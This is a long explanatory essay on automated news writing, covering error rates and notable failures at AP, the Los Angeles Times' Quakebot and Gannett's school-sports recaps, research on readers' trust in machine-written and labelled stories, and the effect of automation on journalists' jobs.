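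The two explanations are hard to separate because templates needed subjects with thousands of similar events a year, and each such event usually matters to very few people. Examples are a small company's quarterly results, a fifth-division match and the sale of a house. Earnings were a partial exception because some readers probably traded on the news. Three years after automating its earnings stories, AP was still looking for another subject like them.

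## How often were the stories wrong, and why?

AP kept its earnings stories plain to avoid errors, and by its own account this worked. In January 2015 Philana Patterson, who oversaw the project, said in White's update on AP's blog that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors" but that mistakes were now rare. She said AP made far fewer than when its staff wrote the stories. That autumn she told Nieman Reports that AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm since the project began. She declined to give exact error rates.

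By then AP had probably sent out more than 10,000 automated earnings stories, so two errors is a rate of at most about one in 5,000. But that rate covers only faults in the software's rules. It leaves out errors nobody noticed and errors caused by wrong numbers from Zacks, the data supplier. AP said these data errors were almost the only kind left.

Lou Ferrara, the AP managing editor behind the project, told Andreas Graefe for Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) that automation had cut the error rate in earnings stories from about 7% to about 1%. He said most of the improvement came from getting rid of typos and transposed digits. One per cent of 10,000 stories is 100, so if both figures are right, AP attributed about one error in fifty to its rules.

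Each story became much less likely to contain an error, but the total number of stories with errors probably rose. At a 7% error rate, about 21 of the 300 stories AP used to write each quarter would have contained errors. At 1%, about 37 of the 3,700 it was producing each quarter by mid-2015 would have.

Ferrara ran the project and supplied the error rates himself, and the guide doesn't explain how AP counted errors. The comparison may also make the software look more accurate than it was. The 300 hand-written stories were mostly about large companies, which investors and rival reporters follow closely, so someone would probably have spotted a wrong profit figure. For the small companies that AP added, the automated story was often the only article, so few people could notice an error. The true error rate for small companies could therefore be well above 1% without anyone outside AP knowing.

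Graefe also noted that a Google search for corrected Automated Insights stories listed thousands of examples. Many of these were probably copies of the same stories on different websites. If they had all been different stories, the error rate would have been far above 1%. Most of the errors were minor, such as the wrong location for a company's headquarters or the wrong end date for its quarter.

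### Netflix and the seven-for-one split

A much worse error appeared in July 2015, when Netflix split its shares seven-to-one. Netflix had announced the split three weeks earlier (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Netflix announces 7-to-1 stock split*). Shareholders received six extra shares for each one they owned, and each share was then worth a seventh as much, so the split itself didn't change the value of anyone's holding. Trading at the new price began on Wednesday 15 July, the same day Netflix published its second-quarter results.

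AP's automated story, headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", reported that the share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when the shares had in fact more than doubled in value. A price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends at two sevenths of its starting level, or about 29%, which looks like a fall of 71%. The actual prices give the same result. The closing price below is calculated from AP's report of after-hours trading, and the January price is calculated from the 71% fall.

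```
closing price, 15 July (new shares)            $98.13
price in January (old shares)                  about $340

what the template compared:  98.13 / 340 - 1   = -71%

January price in new shares: 340 / 7           = about $48.57
correct comparison:          98.13 / 48.57 - 1 = +102%
```

The headline was wrong for the same reason. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, published the same day, reported that the template compared earnings of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. Divided by seven, that forecast was about 4.6 cents per new share. Netflix had therefore beaten the forecast by about 30%, but the template calculated an 81% miss. The *Los Angeles Times*, CNBC and others carried the story.

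All four numbers may have been correct when recorded. The mistake was comparing figures for new shares with those for old ones, and checking each field separately would not have caught it. Patterson blamed the data, because Zacks should have adjusted its figures for the split, and told Nieman Reports, "If the data's bad you get a bad story." Graefe blamed the algorithm for not accounting for the split. Both views are defensible, since either Zacks or AP could have made the adjustment. But the choice affects AP's statistics, because an error blamed on Zacks doesn't count as one of the algorithm's.

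Ferrara said that if the software had used wrong numbers, it was "no different than when a human makes an error". An AP reporter did make an error about the same split on the same day. Liedtke's staff-written story on Netflix's results, amended in *Correction*, originally placed the split a week too early. But Liedtke knew what a split does to a share price, and correctly wrote that the shares had more than doubled and that earnings had beaten forecasts, whereas the template got the whole story backwards. One pair of stories proves little about error rates, but it does suggest that reporters and templates make different kinds of errors.

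### What an alarm would have caught

Alarms for improbable figures, which AP added later, would catch some unadjusted splits and miss others. If the template fails to adjust for a split, it will print this change in the share price:

```
printed change = (1 + true change) / (new shares per old share) - 1
```

| Split | True change since January | Change the template prints |
|---|---|---|
| 7-for-1 (Netflix) | +102% | −71% |
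| 3-for-1 | +20% | −60% |
| 3-for-2 | +10% | −27% |
| 2-for-1 | +40% | −30% |
| 2-for-1 | +100% | 0% |

All these cases except Netflix's are invented. An alarm for falls of more than 50% would stop the first two stories but not the others, which look like ordinary results. The last would report no change in shares that had doubled in value. The usual example of AP's later checks is a 90% fall, and an alarm set at that level would have missed Netflix too. A rule that adjusts old prices and forecasts whenever a company splits its shares would fix every row, but someone has to think of it first. An alarm is still worth having because it can catch cases nobody thought of, if the result looks strange enough.

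### Earthquakes that had not happened

In May 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* published stories about three Californian earthquakes that never took place. The U.S. Geological Survey explains the errors in its *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*. On 29 May, waves from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake off Alaska reached Northern California, where the monitoring software misidentified them as a local earthquake of magnitude 5.1. A day later, a very deep magnitude 7.8 earthquake off Japan produced two more false alerts. A seismologist quickly deleted the reports, but a fault in the distribution software stopped the cancellations from reaching email recipients.

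Quakebot, the paper's earthquake program, wrote up all three, and the human review meant for each draft failed too. Columbia Journalism Review's guide concludes that the editor trusted the algorithm. That seems a little harsh, because the drafts presumably matched the alerts exactly, so an editor who checked every number against its source would have found nothing wrong.

Only separate evidence could have exposed the false alerts, and Graefe points out that some was available. A Geological Survey Twitter account posted how many tweets a minute contained the word "earthquake" in several languages. The count was 56 a minute for the real earthquake off Japan and zero for the false ones. People in California would have tweeted about a magnitude 5 earthquake nearby.

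Two years later, the same check would have prevented a more embarrassing mistake. On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology used new information to revise the location of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. Their revision set off an email alert, and the Geological Survey's software changed the year from 1925 to 2025. Quakebot turned the alert into a story about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. The Associated Press's *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* pointed out that millions of people would have felt an earthquake of that size, but nobody was posting that they had felt one.

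The alert went out at 4:49 p.m., and according to the article's list of updates, the paper noted at 4:55 that the report was wrong. But Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) reports that the retraction took 20 minutes. The paper also deleted what it called an "automated tweet".

A spokesperson told iMediaEthics, a website about journalistic standards, that an editor reviews each Quakebot story before publication. Either an editor approved a report of a huge earthquake that nobody in the area had felt, or the story was published without that review. The more basic problem is that Quakebot's stories were "single-source", as the spokesperson put it, because human review adds little without a second source to check against.

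Few other newsrooms reacted to the alert because it was dated 29 June 2025, according to BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*. The date was even in the email's subject line, as Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) noted. Quakebot's template may have hidden the year from the editor, since its stories in 2014 gave only the day of the week. If that was still so in 2017, the draft, produced on a Wednesday afternoon, would have placed the earthquake on a Sunday, which is much easier to overlook than a date eight years in the future. A one-line rule that rejects earthquakes dated in the future would have stopped the story.

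iMediaEthics quotes the technology site Gizmodo as calling this Quakebot's first known major mistake, which overlooks the three false stories of 2015. Gizmodo also wrote that Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes. Four false stories among several hundred would be a rate of very roughly 1%, about the same as Ferrara's figure for AP. Quakebot's errors were more serious, though, since the events themselves were false.

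The Geological Survey changed its software after 2017 and added a step in which a person confirms such alerts, but false reports still got through. In March 2020 an analyst accidentally released a false report of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in Northern California, which the system had created from seismic waves from Russia. On 4 December 2025 the separate early-warning system, ShakeAlert, told people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the Nevada border that never happened. KQED reported that at least four seismic stations had detected ground motion. Members of Congress wrote to ask for an explanation, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office's *False Earthquake Alert* (2025). The Geological Survey argues that faster alerts bring more false ones, and that stricter checks would hold back real earthquakes. A newsroom that publishes straight from the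 feed also accepts more false reports in exchange for speed.

### "Close encounters of the athletic kind"

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began running automated recaps of high-school games, using software from Lede AI. In one recap, the *Columbus Dispatch* reported that Worthington Christian had beaten Westerville North 2–1 at soccer, but printed the names of the blank fields where the teams' nicknames should have been. WGBH's *High schoolers can do what AI can't* (2023) mocked the error with the line "Go WINNING_TEAM_MASCOTS!" Other recaps described games as a "close encounter of the athletic kind" or opened with two paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words.

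Lede AI used templates, although much of the mockery, which came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, was aimed at AI. Its chief executive, Jay Allred, explained the system in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. It took scores from ScoreStream, a service whose results often come from fans, sorted each game into a scenario such as a blowout or a comeback, and filled in a template from a library. Allred said that a person had written "every single word, every comma, every semicolon" in the database, and that two others had checked it. He had a product to defend, but the visible blank supports his account, because faulty templates produce that kind of error.

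Examples collected by Futurism also seem to come from a rule. On 25 August a Philadelphia-area website reported that "a suffocating defense" had helped Upper Dublin beat Kennett 21–0, and Richland Source used the same phrase for Ontario's 35–0 win over Centerburg. Both losing teams failed to score, which was probably the condition that triggered the sentence.

Allred's explanation for the missing nicknames fits the published sentence better than Martinez's. Allred said his company had rushed to write custom code for Gannett before a launch in six or seven large markets, and that the code had bugs. Martinez wrote in *You won't find AI covering our local sports* that whoever reported the score had forgotten to enter the teams' names, but the published sentence included the names of both schools. In either case, the program should have stopped when it found a blank it couldn't fill, and a search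 for field names in the finished text would have caught the problem.

A person had deliberately written the strange phrases into the code, presumably as a joke, which a reader might have found funny once. Allred at first seemed to connect them with the launch, until his interviewer, Micah Loewinger, said he had found more than 140 articles on Richland Source that year with "close encounters of the athletic kind" or something similar. Fifty of them had "close encounter of the winning kind" in the headline. Allred then agreed that the wording had been in the code for years.

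Gannett paused the project, and said it was experimenting with automation and AI to build tools for its journalists and add content. Allred called the pause indefinite. His company deleted the phrases people had complained about, which he said was simple to do. He also worried that the software could have done "real harm" if it had been writing about arrests.

### Three causes

Most of the known errors have one of three causes, although some have two.

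| Cause | Examples | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The false earthquakes of 2015; a mistyped profit figure | A second, independent source |
| Missing or faulty rule | Netflix's share split; an earthquake dated 2025; the blank nicknames | A rule for the case, or an alarm that holds the story |
| Wording that doesn't suit the case | "Close encounters of the athletic kind" | Reading many of the stories together |

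Wrong data seems to have been the most common cause of errors, at least at AP. The risk was greater where amateurs entered the figures. According to Tow Center's *Limitations*, AP found lower-division college sport harder to automate than it had expected, because coaches often typed in the statistics and nobody checked them rigorously. AP's standards editor, Tom Kent, advised newsrooms to check data from such sources with particular care.

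The 2017 earthquake belongs in two rows, because the date was wrong and Quakebot had no rule to reject it. Netflix arguably does too. Newsrooms can't stop suppliers from making mistakes, but they can write rules that keep their software from publishing some of them, so "the data were wrong" is a weaker excuse than AP and the *Los Angeles Times* suggested.

The causes also differ in how many stories they affect. If someone at Zacks mistypes a number, one company's story is wrong, but a faulty rule makes every story that meets its condition wrong. If a template mishandled an unusual type of company that made up 5% of the total, it would produce 185 wrong stories in a quarter with 3,700, many of them in the few weeks when most companies report. A reporter with the same misunderstanding might write a handful before an editor noticed. Kent recommended testing thoroughly before publication, then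 having an editor check every story until the error rate was acceptable, and doing only occasional spot checks after that.

### Checking 52,000 stories

Even careful checking is difficult. ProPublica found errors in most of the first drafts of its school descriptions from Narrative Science. According to ProPublica's *How to edit 52,000 stories at once*, its staff and the vendor's engineers exchanged about half a dozen sample texts at a time until the descriptions were clear and accurate. The text kept differing slightly from the charts beside it because Narrative Science was redoing some complicated calculations. ProPublica fixed this by sending the company its own results to use.

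The software could phrase the same fact in several ways, so approving one description didn't mean the others were right. Some edits that improved one school's description made another's worse. Sentences that were correct for some schools were wrong for others, "often subtly". Nobody could read all 52,000 descriptions, so the editors checked random samples and asked readers to report anything strange.

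A random sample can measure the overall error rate, but it can easily miss rare faults. If an editor reads 300 randomly chosen descriptions and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the descriptions are wrong, which could still mean about 520 of the 52,000 schools. (ProPublica did not publish its sample size, so 300 is an illustration.) If a faulty sentence appears only for 50 unusual schools, a sample of 300 has about a one in four chance of including any of them. Editors can do better by deliberately reading the descriptions of the most unusual schools, such as the smallest or those with missing figures.

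ProPublica also had the advantage of publishing all the descriptions on its own website, so it could correct every copy if it found a mistake. AP has to send out a correction and rely on each customer to use it. The correction to the staff-written Netflix story, for instance, appeared on a Canadian news site as a new article headed "Correction". A site that had run the original and missed the correction would have kept showing the error.

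AP corrected its automated Netflix story, and the *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC soon carried the right figures. Some other sites didn't update their copies, and Nieman Reports found uncorrected versions still online that autumn. This can happen to any wire story, but a site that publishes thousands of earnings reports automatically is less likely to have someone watching for corrections. The main protection against lasting errors may be that many sites soon delete these stories.

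## Did readers trust automated stories?

Few readers saw a mistake like the one in AP's Netflix story, so their opinion of automated news depended mostly on ordinary, correct stories. Researchers have been testing that opinion since the early 2010s. Their results look contradictory because two questions were often mixed up: how readers rate a text when they don't know who wrote it, and how they react when they learn that software wrote it.

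Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of the byline from that of the real author in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, an online experiment with 986 people from a German volunteer panel. Each person rated two short articles, one about football and one about shares. Journalists had written some of the articles and software the others. The researchers assigned the bylines independently, so some people read a computer's text under a human byline and others the reverse. Articles with a human byline got slightly higher ratings, whoever had really written them. The real author mattered more. People found the computer's articles more credible and higher in journalistic expertise, but less readable.

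### The text without a byline

*Enter the Robot Journalist*, published in 2014 by Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University, is the best-known early test. A few dozen students read one of two reports of an American football game, one by a journalist and one by software, without knowing which they had. They described the software's report as boring but objective, and many couldn't tell who had written it. The only statistically reliable difference was that students found the journalist's report more pleasant to read. With so few readers, the test could have detected only large differences, so the lack of one on the other questions is weak evidence that students saw the reports as equal.

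Haim and Graefe (2017), in *Automated News*, found that people expected human-written news to be more readable and of higher quality than automated news, but no more credible. When people read a single article, they rated the two kinds about the same. When they saw two articles at once, they preferred the journalist's for readability and the computer's for credibility. The single-article result is more useful for newspapers, because hardly anyone reads two reports of the same event side by side.

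*Too many numbers and worse word choice*, a later study by Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri and colleagues at LMU Munich, was the most thorough test of the text itself. The researchers showed 24 data-based articles, half automated and half written by journalists, to 3,135 online news readers. Readers found the automated articles harder to understand, partly because they contained too many numbers, but were equally satisfied with the tone and flow of both kinds.

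This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, most of which used only a few articles, so one unusually good or bad story could decide the result. It is also consistent with local editors' complaints about the number of figures in RADAR's copy. But it doesn't fit the common view that automated stories were mainly dull, perhaps because the human-written articles were also about data, and a journalist's article about hospital waiting times can be dull too.

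The term "readability" is also confusing, because researchers usually measured it by asking whether an article was "entertaining", "interesting", "vivid" or "well written", which has little to do with whether readers understood it. An earnings report can fail on all four and still give an investor the information they need. Confusing numbers are a more serious fault in such a story, because its whole purpose is to report numbers.

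### The same text with a machine byline

A machine byline could make readers think less of a story or more of it. They may trust a journalist's expertise or like feeling that a person is addressing them, but they may also assume that a machine has no political opinions and is therefore more objective.

In the first experiment in T. Franklin Waddell's *A robot wrote this?* (2018), 129 Americans read the same story about election polls, some with a human byline and others with a machine's. Those who saw the machine byline found the news less credible. Since nothing else differed, the byline must have caused the gap, although 129 people are too few to measure its size precisely.

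Graefe and Bohlken (2020) combined 12 such experiments in *Automated Journalism*, a meta-analysis, which is a statistical pooling of many studies. They give the total as 4,473 participants, although the rows of their own table add up to 4,437. They expressed every result as Cohen's d, which allows comparison between studies that used different rating scales:

```
d = (average rating of human-written news - average rating of automated news)
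    / standard deviation of the ratings
```

A positive d means that people preferred human-written news. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a reader of the automated version about 64% of the time at a d of 0.5, compared with 50% at a d of zero.

| What readers compared | Credibility | Quality | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text under different bylines | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
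| Different texts with no byline | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Different texts with true bylines | −0.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| All comparisons together | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The top row isolates the effect of the byline, and a human byline raised ratings on every measure. The results in the other rows depend on which articles the researchers chose. In the quality column, readers rated human-written texts higher when they saw no byline, and rated the same text higher when it had a human byline. Yet when the articles carried their true bylines, which combines the two comparisons, readers rated the automated stories higher. This makes sense only if the experiments used articles of different quality. Graefe and Bohlken draw no practical conclusions from the comparisons without bylines, because the human articles in them may have been better.

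The readability figures are too large to believe. Most of the 12 experiments used a five-point scale. If human-written articles scored a full point higher on such a scale, d could reach 5.1 only if about 96% of each group gave the same score, and readers don't agree that much. One possible cause is a mix-up between standard deviations and standard errors, since Graefe and Bohlken collected both from the original papers. In a group of 100 people the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so using it by mistake would make d ten times too big. That is a guess, but the same mistake could have affected other numbers in the table. The finding that people preferred reading the human-written articles is more reliable than any estimate of how much they preferred them.

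Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), pooled 30 experiments and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. It had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news, but the effect was negative for social and political topics. The credibility finding is compatible with the zero at the bottom of Graefe and Bohlken's table, which averages comparisons with opposite effects, including many in which the articles themselves differed. Wang and Huang studied how people judge news presented as machine-written, which is closest to the table's top row. There, both meta-analyses find a penalty but disagree about its size. Wang and Huang's smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth, because it rests on more experiments and Graefe and Bohlken's effect sizes are doubtful.

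### From ratings to reading

Eight of Graefe and Bohlken's 12 experiments used sports stories and six used financial ones. They are therefore a fair test of the automated news that newspapers published, but a poor guide to how people would react to automated stories about crime or foreign affairs.

The participants were less typical. All the Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Someone unfamiliar with a football team may be bored by a match report that a player's family would enjoy. Graefe and Bohlken point out that readers who would otherwise get no news about a match may be happy to get any.

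The experiments also lasted only a few minutes, and ratings of a single article don't measure the effect of repetition. A person who reads the same template every Saturday will eventually notice its stock phrases, as the public radio journalist Micah Loewinger did with Lede AI's school-sports recaps.

People in experiments are more likely to notice who wrote a story than people reading the news are. AP puts its note about Automated Insights at the bottom of its earnings stories, which many readers probably never reach. In 2025, 77% of people in six countries said they used news daily, but only 19% said they saw AI labels on it daily (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, 2025). A year later, in nine countries, 24% had seen a label in the past week (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). We can't tell from these answers how many people missed a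 label and how many never had one to see. Either way, most readers of automated stories probably didn't react to the byline.

The best evidence of how readers behaved, rather than what they said, is still the rise in trading that followed AP's automated earnings stories. The investors either didn't see AP's note about the software or weren't put off by it.

### When the writer was ChatGPT

The weaknesses of templates are visible in their prose, and LLMs don't share most of them. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers notice any difference. In the study, 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland each read two short excerpts about Swiss politics. One group read excerpts from articles by the public broadcaster SRF, a second read versions ChatGPT had rewritten, and a third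 read versions ChatGPT had generated entirely. Participants didn't know at first which kind they had.

All three groups gave similar ratings for expertise, readability and credibility, although the researchers had predicted lower ratings for both AI versions. The readability gap that earlier studies kept finding with templates had therefore disappeared or become much smaller. The experiment could still have missed a small gap, but one as large as Graefe and Bohlken's would have been obvious. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 0.2 in Cohen's d, and the researchers had planned the study to detect gaps of 0.3.

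Although the paper is from 2026, the experiment took place in May 2024, and newer models write better than ChatGPT did then. The AI versions were also based on articles that journalists had reported. The result therefore shows that people found ChatGPT's prose acceptable, but it doesn't show whether they would trust a story if an LLM had gathered the facts.

The researchers then told people how their excerpts had been produced. Those who had read an AI version became more willing to go on reading the article than those who had read SRF's text. Gilardi and colleagues attribute this to momentary curiosity, which seems right, because the three groups were equally willing to read AI-generated news in future, even though those who had read an AI version had found it as good as the others.

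Most other experiments since 2024 have found that labels do some harm. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, in *"Or they could just not use it?"*, showed Americans real AI-generated news. People found it less trustworthy when it carried an AI label, but no less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news most and knew most about journalism. It largely went away when the article listed the sources the AI had used. Template stories have an advantage here, since an earnings report can name its data supplier in one line, as AP's do.

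Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people think a headline was less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Much of it came from people assuming that AI had written the headline without human help. Toff and Simon's readers didn't think labelled articles were less accurate, but they had full articles to judge. The label probably matters more on a headline because people have little else to judge by.

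Researchers at the University of Kansas showed people the same article, about the sweetener aspartame, under five bylines ranging from a staff writer to AI alone, with various kinds of collaboration in between. *Readers Trust News Less When AI is Involved* (Lennon, 2024) reports that the more people thought AI had contributed, the less credible they found the article. A similarly titled account, *Readers trust news less when AI is involved* (2024), adds that people often reacted negatively without understanding what AI had done. A newsroom that disclosed using AI only to tidy up a reporter's grammar could therefore lose nearly as much credibility as one that disclosed using it to write the story.

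Not every study finds a loss of trust. In their review, Gilardi and colleagues cite work by Gregory Gondwe in which clear labels increased trust where digital literacy and local relevance were high. They also note that readers judge AI-generated articles to be less biased than human ones only when they don't know that AI wrote them. If so, a publisher that labels its stories honestly gains little from a machine's supposed neutrality.

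### The story or the outlet?

Labelling a story as automated usually lowers readers' trust in it a little, whether it was produced from a template or by generative AI. It is much less clear whether the label also lowers trust in the outlet that publishes it. Most experiments measured reactions to one or two articles, but a reader's trust in a newspaper depends on years of reading it. To measure the effect on the outlet, researchers would have to follow a real newspaper's readers before and after it began labelling, and compare them with readers of a paper that didn't.

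The limited evidence points in two directions. Toff and Simon's finding about people who already trust the news suggests that a publisher has most to lose with its loyal readers. But in Simon and colleagues' 2025 survey, 57% of people who strongly trusted the news thought journalists usually checked AI output before publishing it, against 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Loyal readers may therefore assume that someone has checked a labelled story. Only a third of all respondents thought journalists usually made these checks, and the sceptical majority would have been right about the thousands of AP earnings stories published without human review.

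Publishers therefore have a reason not to label automated stories. Graefe and Bohlken worried in 2020 that their results might lead news organisations to hide automation. About 15% of people in the 2025 survey often or always suspected that outlets used AI without labelling it. Hiding it is risky because readers who find out may blame the outlet as well as the story, though none of the experiments described here tested that.

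### What people say they want

People are much more negative about AI news in surveys than when they rate actual articles. In an earlier Swiss survey that Gilardi and colleagues cite, 29% of people said they would read news made entirely by AI, 55% would read news made with AI's help, and 84% would read news made without it. But when 599 people in Switzerland later rated articles of each kind, their ratings were about equal. Survey respondents have to imagine an AI article, and may well imagine a bad one.

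In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2024, 52% of Americans and 63% of British people said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. The 2025 report gave the share who were comfortable instead. Across all the countries surveyed, 18% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, according to UTS's *Putting the AI cart before the news horse* (2025). In Australia the figure was 21%, and 45% were comfortable with news made mostly by journalists with some help from AI. The two years' figures can't be compared directly, because many people are neither comfortable nor uncomfortable.

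In the summer of 2025, Simon and colleagues asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with news made with different amounts of AI. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% when a person was involved, 43% when a journalist led and AI helped, and 62% when people did all the work. Over half accepted AI for correcting grammar or translating, but only 19% accepted artificial presenters or authors. Judging by these answers, writing stories is among the jobs people least want automated, although it was the first that newsrooms automated in public.

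The newest figures, from Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), cover nine countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% were again comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with news made by AI with some human oversight. The fall from 21% to 19% is too small to mean anything, especially with three more countries in the survey. According to a note at the end of that article, it was itself drafted by software and edited by Romy Abu-Fadel, which makes it AI-generated news with human oversight.

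For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute concentrated on chatbots as a source of news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who didn't. Using chatbots may have made people trust them, or people who already trusted them may have been the ones who started using them. In Britain, where use was lowest, only 6% trusted chatbots' answers, according to the institute's summary of the survey.

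Graefe and Bohlken thought in 2020 that readers might get used to automated news as it became more common. So far, use of generative AI has grown much faster than comfort with news made by it. The share of people using generative AI weekly to get information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026, while the share comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12% from 2025 to 2026.

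## What happened to journalists' jobs?

The best-known evidence about how automation affected journalists' jobs is AP's claim that it freed 20% of its staff's time. AP's managers worded the claim in three ways during 2015, and the versions differ in meaning.

In January, Philana Patterson, who oversaw the rollout, gave the first estimate, telling White in an interview for AP's blog that automation had freed about 20% of "the time that we had spread throughout the staff in producing earnings reports". *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that Lou Ferrara, the managing editor, told a publishers' congress later that year that it had freed about 20% of staff time, which sounds like a claim about the whole agency. By autumn, according to Nieman Reports, he estimated the saving at 20% of the staff's time across the business desk.

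The first and last versions are far apart, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the desk had 15 people, each working 520 hours a quarter, and each of the 300 earnings stories AP wrote by hand took two hours.

| What the 20% refers to | Calculation | Hours freed per quarter | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on earnings reports | 20% of 300 × 2 | 120 | about a quarter of one |
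| The business desk's time | 20% of 15 × 520 | 1,560 | 3 |

The larger figure would be right only if each hand-written story had taken more than five hours and the software had saved all of that time. But AP's journalists kept adding to some of the stories about those 300 companies and monitoring the rest. If the desk was bigger, the larger figure is even harder to believe. Patterson's version is more plausible because it accounts for the work that remained. Ferrara may have been thinking of the few weeks each quarter when most companies report earnings, when the software could well have saved close to a fifth of the desk's time.

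Both versions are managers' estimates, and neither manager supported them with a record of hours. Diakopoulos writes for Nieman Lab that software could take over about 15% of a reporter's job and 9% of an editor's. If Ferrara was right about the desk, earnings stories alone had taken up a larger share of its time than that.

### Where the time went

AP said it used the time automation freed to do better journalism. Lisa Gibbs, the business editor, told Nieman Reports that her team could again do medium-sized investigations it had lacked time for. She cited a piece on the lack of oversight of stem cell clinics by Matthew Perrone, who covers the US Food and Drug Administration. AP gave him time to visit some of the clinics. Ferrara and Patterson also wanted the business desk to pay more attention to social media and material posted by the public, so some of the time probably went to that.

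This evidence consists of one named article and several statements of intent. A count of the desk's investigations before and after 2014 would be better. Patterson also said that staff had reacted well, which is plausible because they disliked writing earnings reports, but she was speaking as their manager on the company's blog.

Automation also created a few jobs. In 2015 AP hired its first news automation editor, Justin Myers, who spent his first months asking reporters, editors and producers how they used their time and which chores software could take over. He was represented by the News Media Guild, the union for AP's journalists, so AP kept this work under the union's contract.

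At RADAR, the British local data service, checking a template took three people, according to Nieman Lab. One journalist read a sample of the stories, a second traced the claims back to the original data, and an editor reviewed the template's logic. RADAR had seven journalists in 2019, and the *Washington Post* had about five people working full time on Heliograf. With Myers, that makes about 13 jobs at three of the best-known users, though the *Post* may have filled some of its five with existing staff.

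Diakopoulos concluded from AP and RADAR that automation was far from destroying journalism jobs. These are unusual cases to generalise from because both sell stories to other newsrooms, so any jobs their automated stories replaced were probably at their customers. Some work also moved to companies outside journalism. Analysts at Zacks read the earnings releases that AP's reporters used to read, and staff at Everysport phoned Swedish referees for scores.

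### Did templates cost anyone a staff job?

There is no well-documented case of a newspaper or news agency laying off staff writers because templates had taken over their stories. The closest thing to a finding is in Lindén's *Algorithms for journalism*, an essay based on case studies at three news outlets. It lists the loss of journalists' jobs as one effect of automating routine tasks, alongside greater efficiency and job satisfaction and new work that requires computational thinking. Three outlets are enough to show that such losses can happen, but not how common they are.

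Other evidence is weaker still. In 2019 the journalism professor Dan Kennedy tweeted about more layoffs at the *Boston Herald* and noted that its owner, MediaNews Group, was turning to AI to cover high-school sports, according to *Repetitive journalism will soon get automated* (rishsriv, 2019). The two things happened at the same company at about the same time, but that doesn't establish that the people laid off had covered school sports, or that the company would have kept them without the software.

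The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against large job losses than against small ones. If software had replaced dozens of writers at one agency, a union would almost certainly have said so publicly. Small losses are much easier to miss. Earnings and election briefs took up a few hours of many people's work, so few jobs consisted entirely of stories a template could write. A publisher could save those hours by not replacing someone who retired, without having to explain why. Researchers who studied automated news also mostly interviewed people who still worked with it, so they were unlikely to hear from anyone it had replaced.

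### The people paid by the match

Freelancers probably lost the most work to templates, and employment statistics don't include them. The clearest case is MittMedia, which spent €500,000 on freelancers in 2014 and then automated its match reports. Its output afterwards implies that people had been writing between 6,700 and 8,000 reports a year. If freelancers wrote nearly all of them and the whole sum went on match reports, they earned about €60 to €75 per report, and someone who covered 35 matches in a season would have lost at most about €2,600.

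If the estimate is roughly right, this was a side income for most of them, and nobody seems to have counted how many people lost it. MittMedia could truthfully say that it had reassigned its sports reporters to better stories, because the people it no longer needed had never been on its staff.

The effect on American stringers, freelancers whom newspapers pay by the game, is less clear. Some of Gannett's automated school recaps may have replaced a stringer's report, while others covered games that no newspaper had paid anyone to attend. The Big Ten Network had relied on summaries from university sports offices, which presumably kept writing them for their own websites.

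### Microsoft and the MSN editors

The best-documented case of software replacing news workers came in 2020 and did not involve template writing. Microsoft told contractors who produced its MSN news service that it would not keep them on after 30 June. About 50 were in the United States and 27 in Britain, according to Engadget's *Microsoft cuts dozens of staff as it shifts to AI for MSN*.

MSN had stopped gathering its own news in 2014 and paid other publishers for their articles. The contractors found trending stories from these partners, rewrote headlines and added better pictures, according to The Chronicle. They also planned coverage and kept the editorial calendars. They already used algorithms to spot stories, and one contractor said the work had been "semi-automated for a few months but now it's full speed ahead". The Seattle Times (2020) noted that Microsoft could make the change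 more easily because its editors chose stories instead of writing them.

MSN's software selected finished articles on any subject instead of writing its own, so it didn't need a data feed. It also made different mistakes from software that writes stories. Soon after the announcement, the singer Jade Thirlwall complained that MSN had illustrated a story with a picture of the other mixed-race member of her group.

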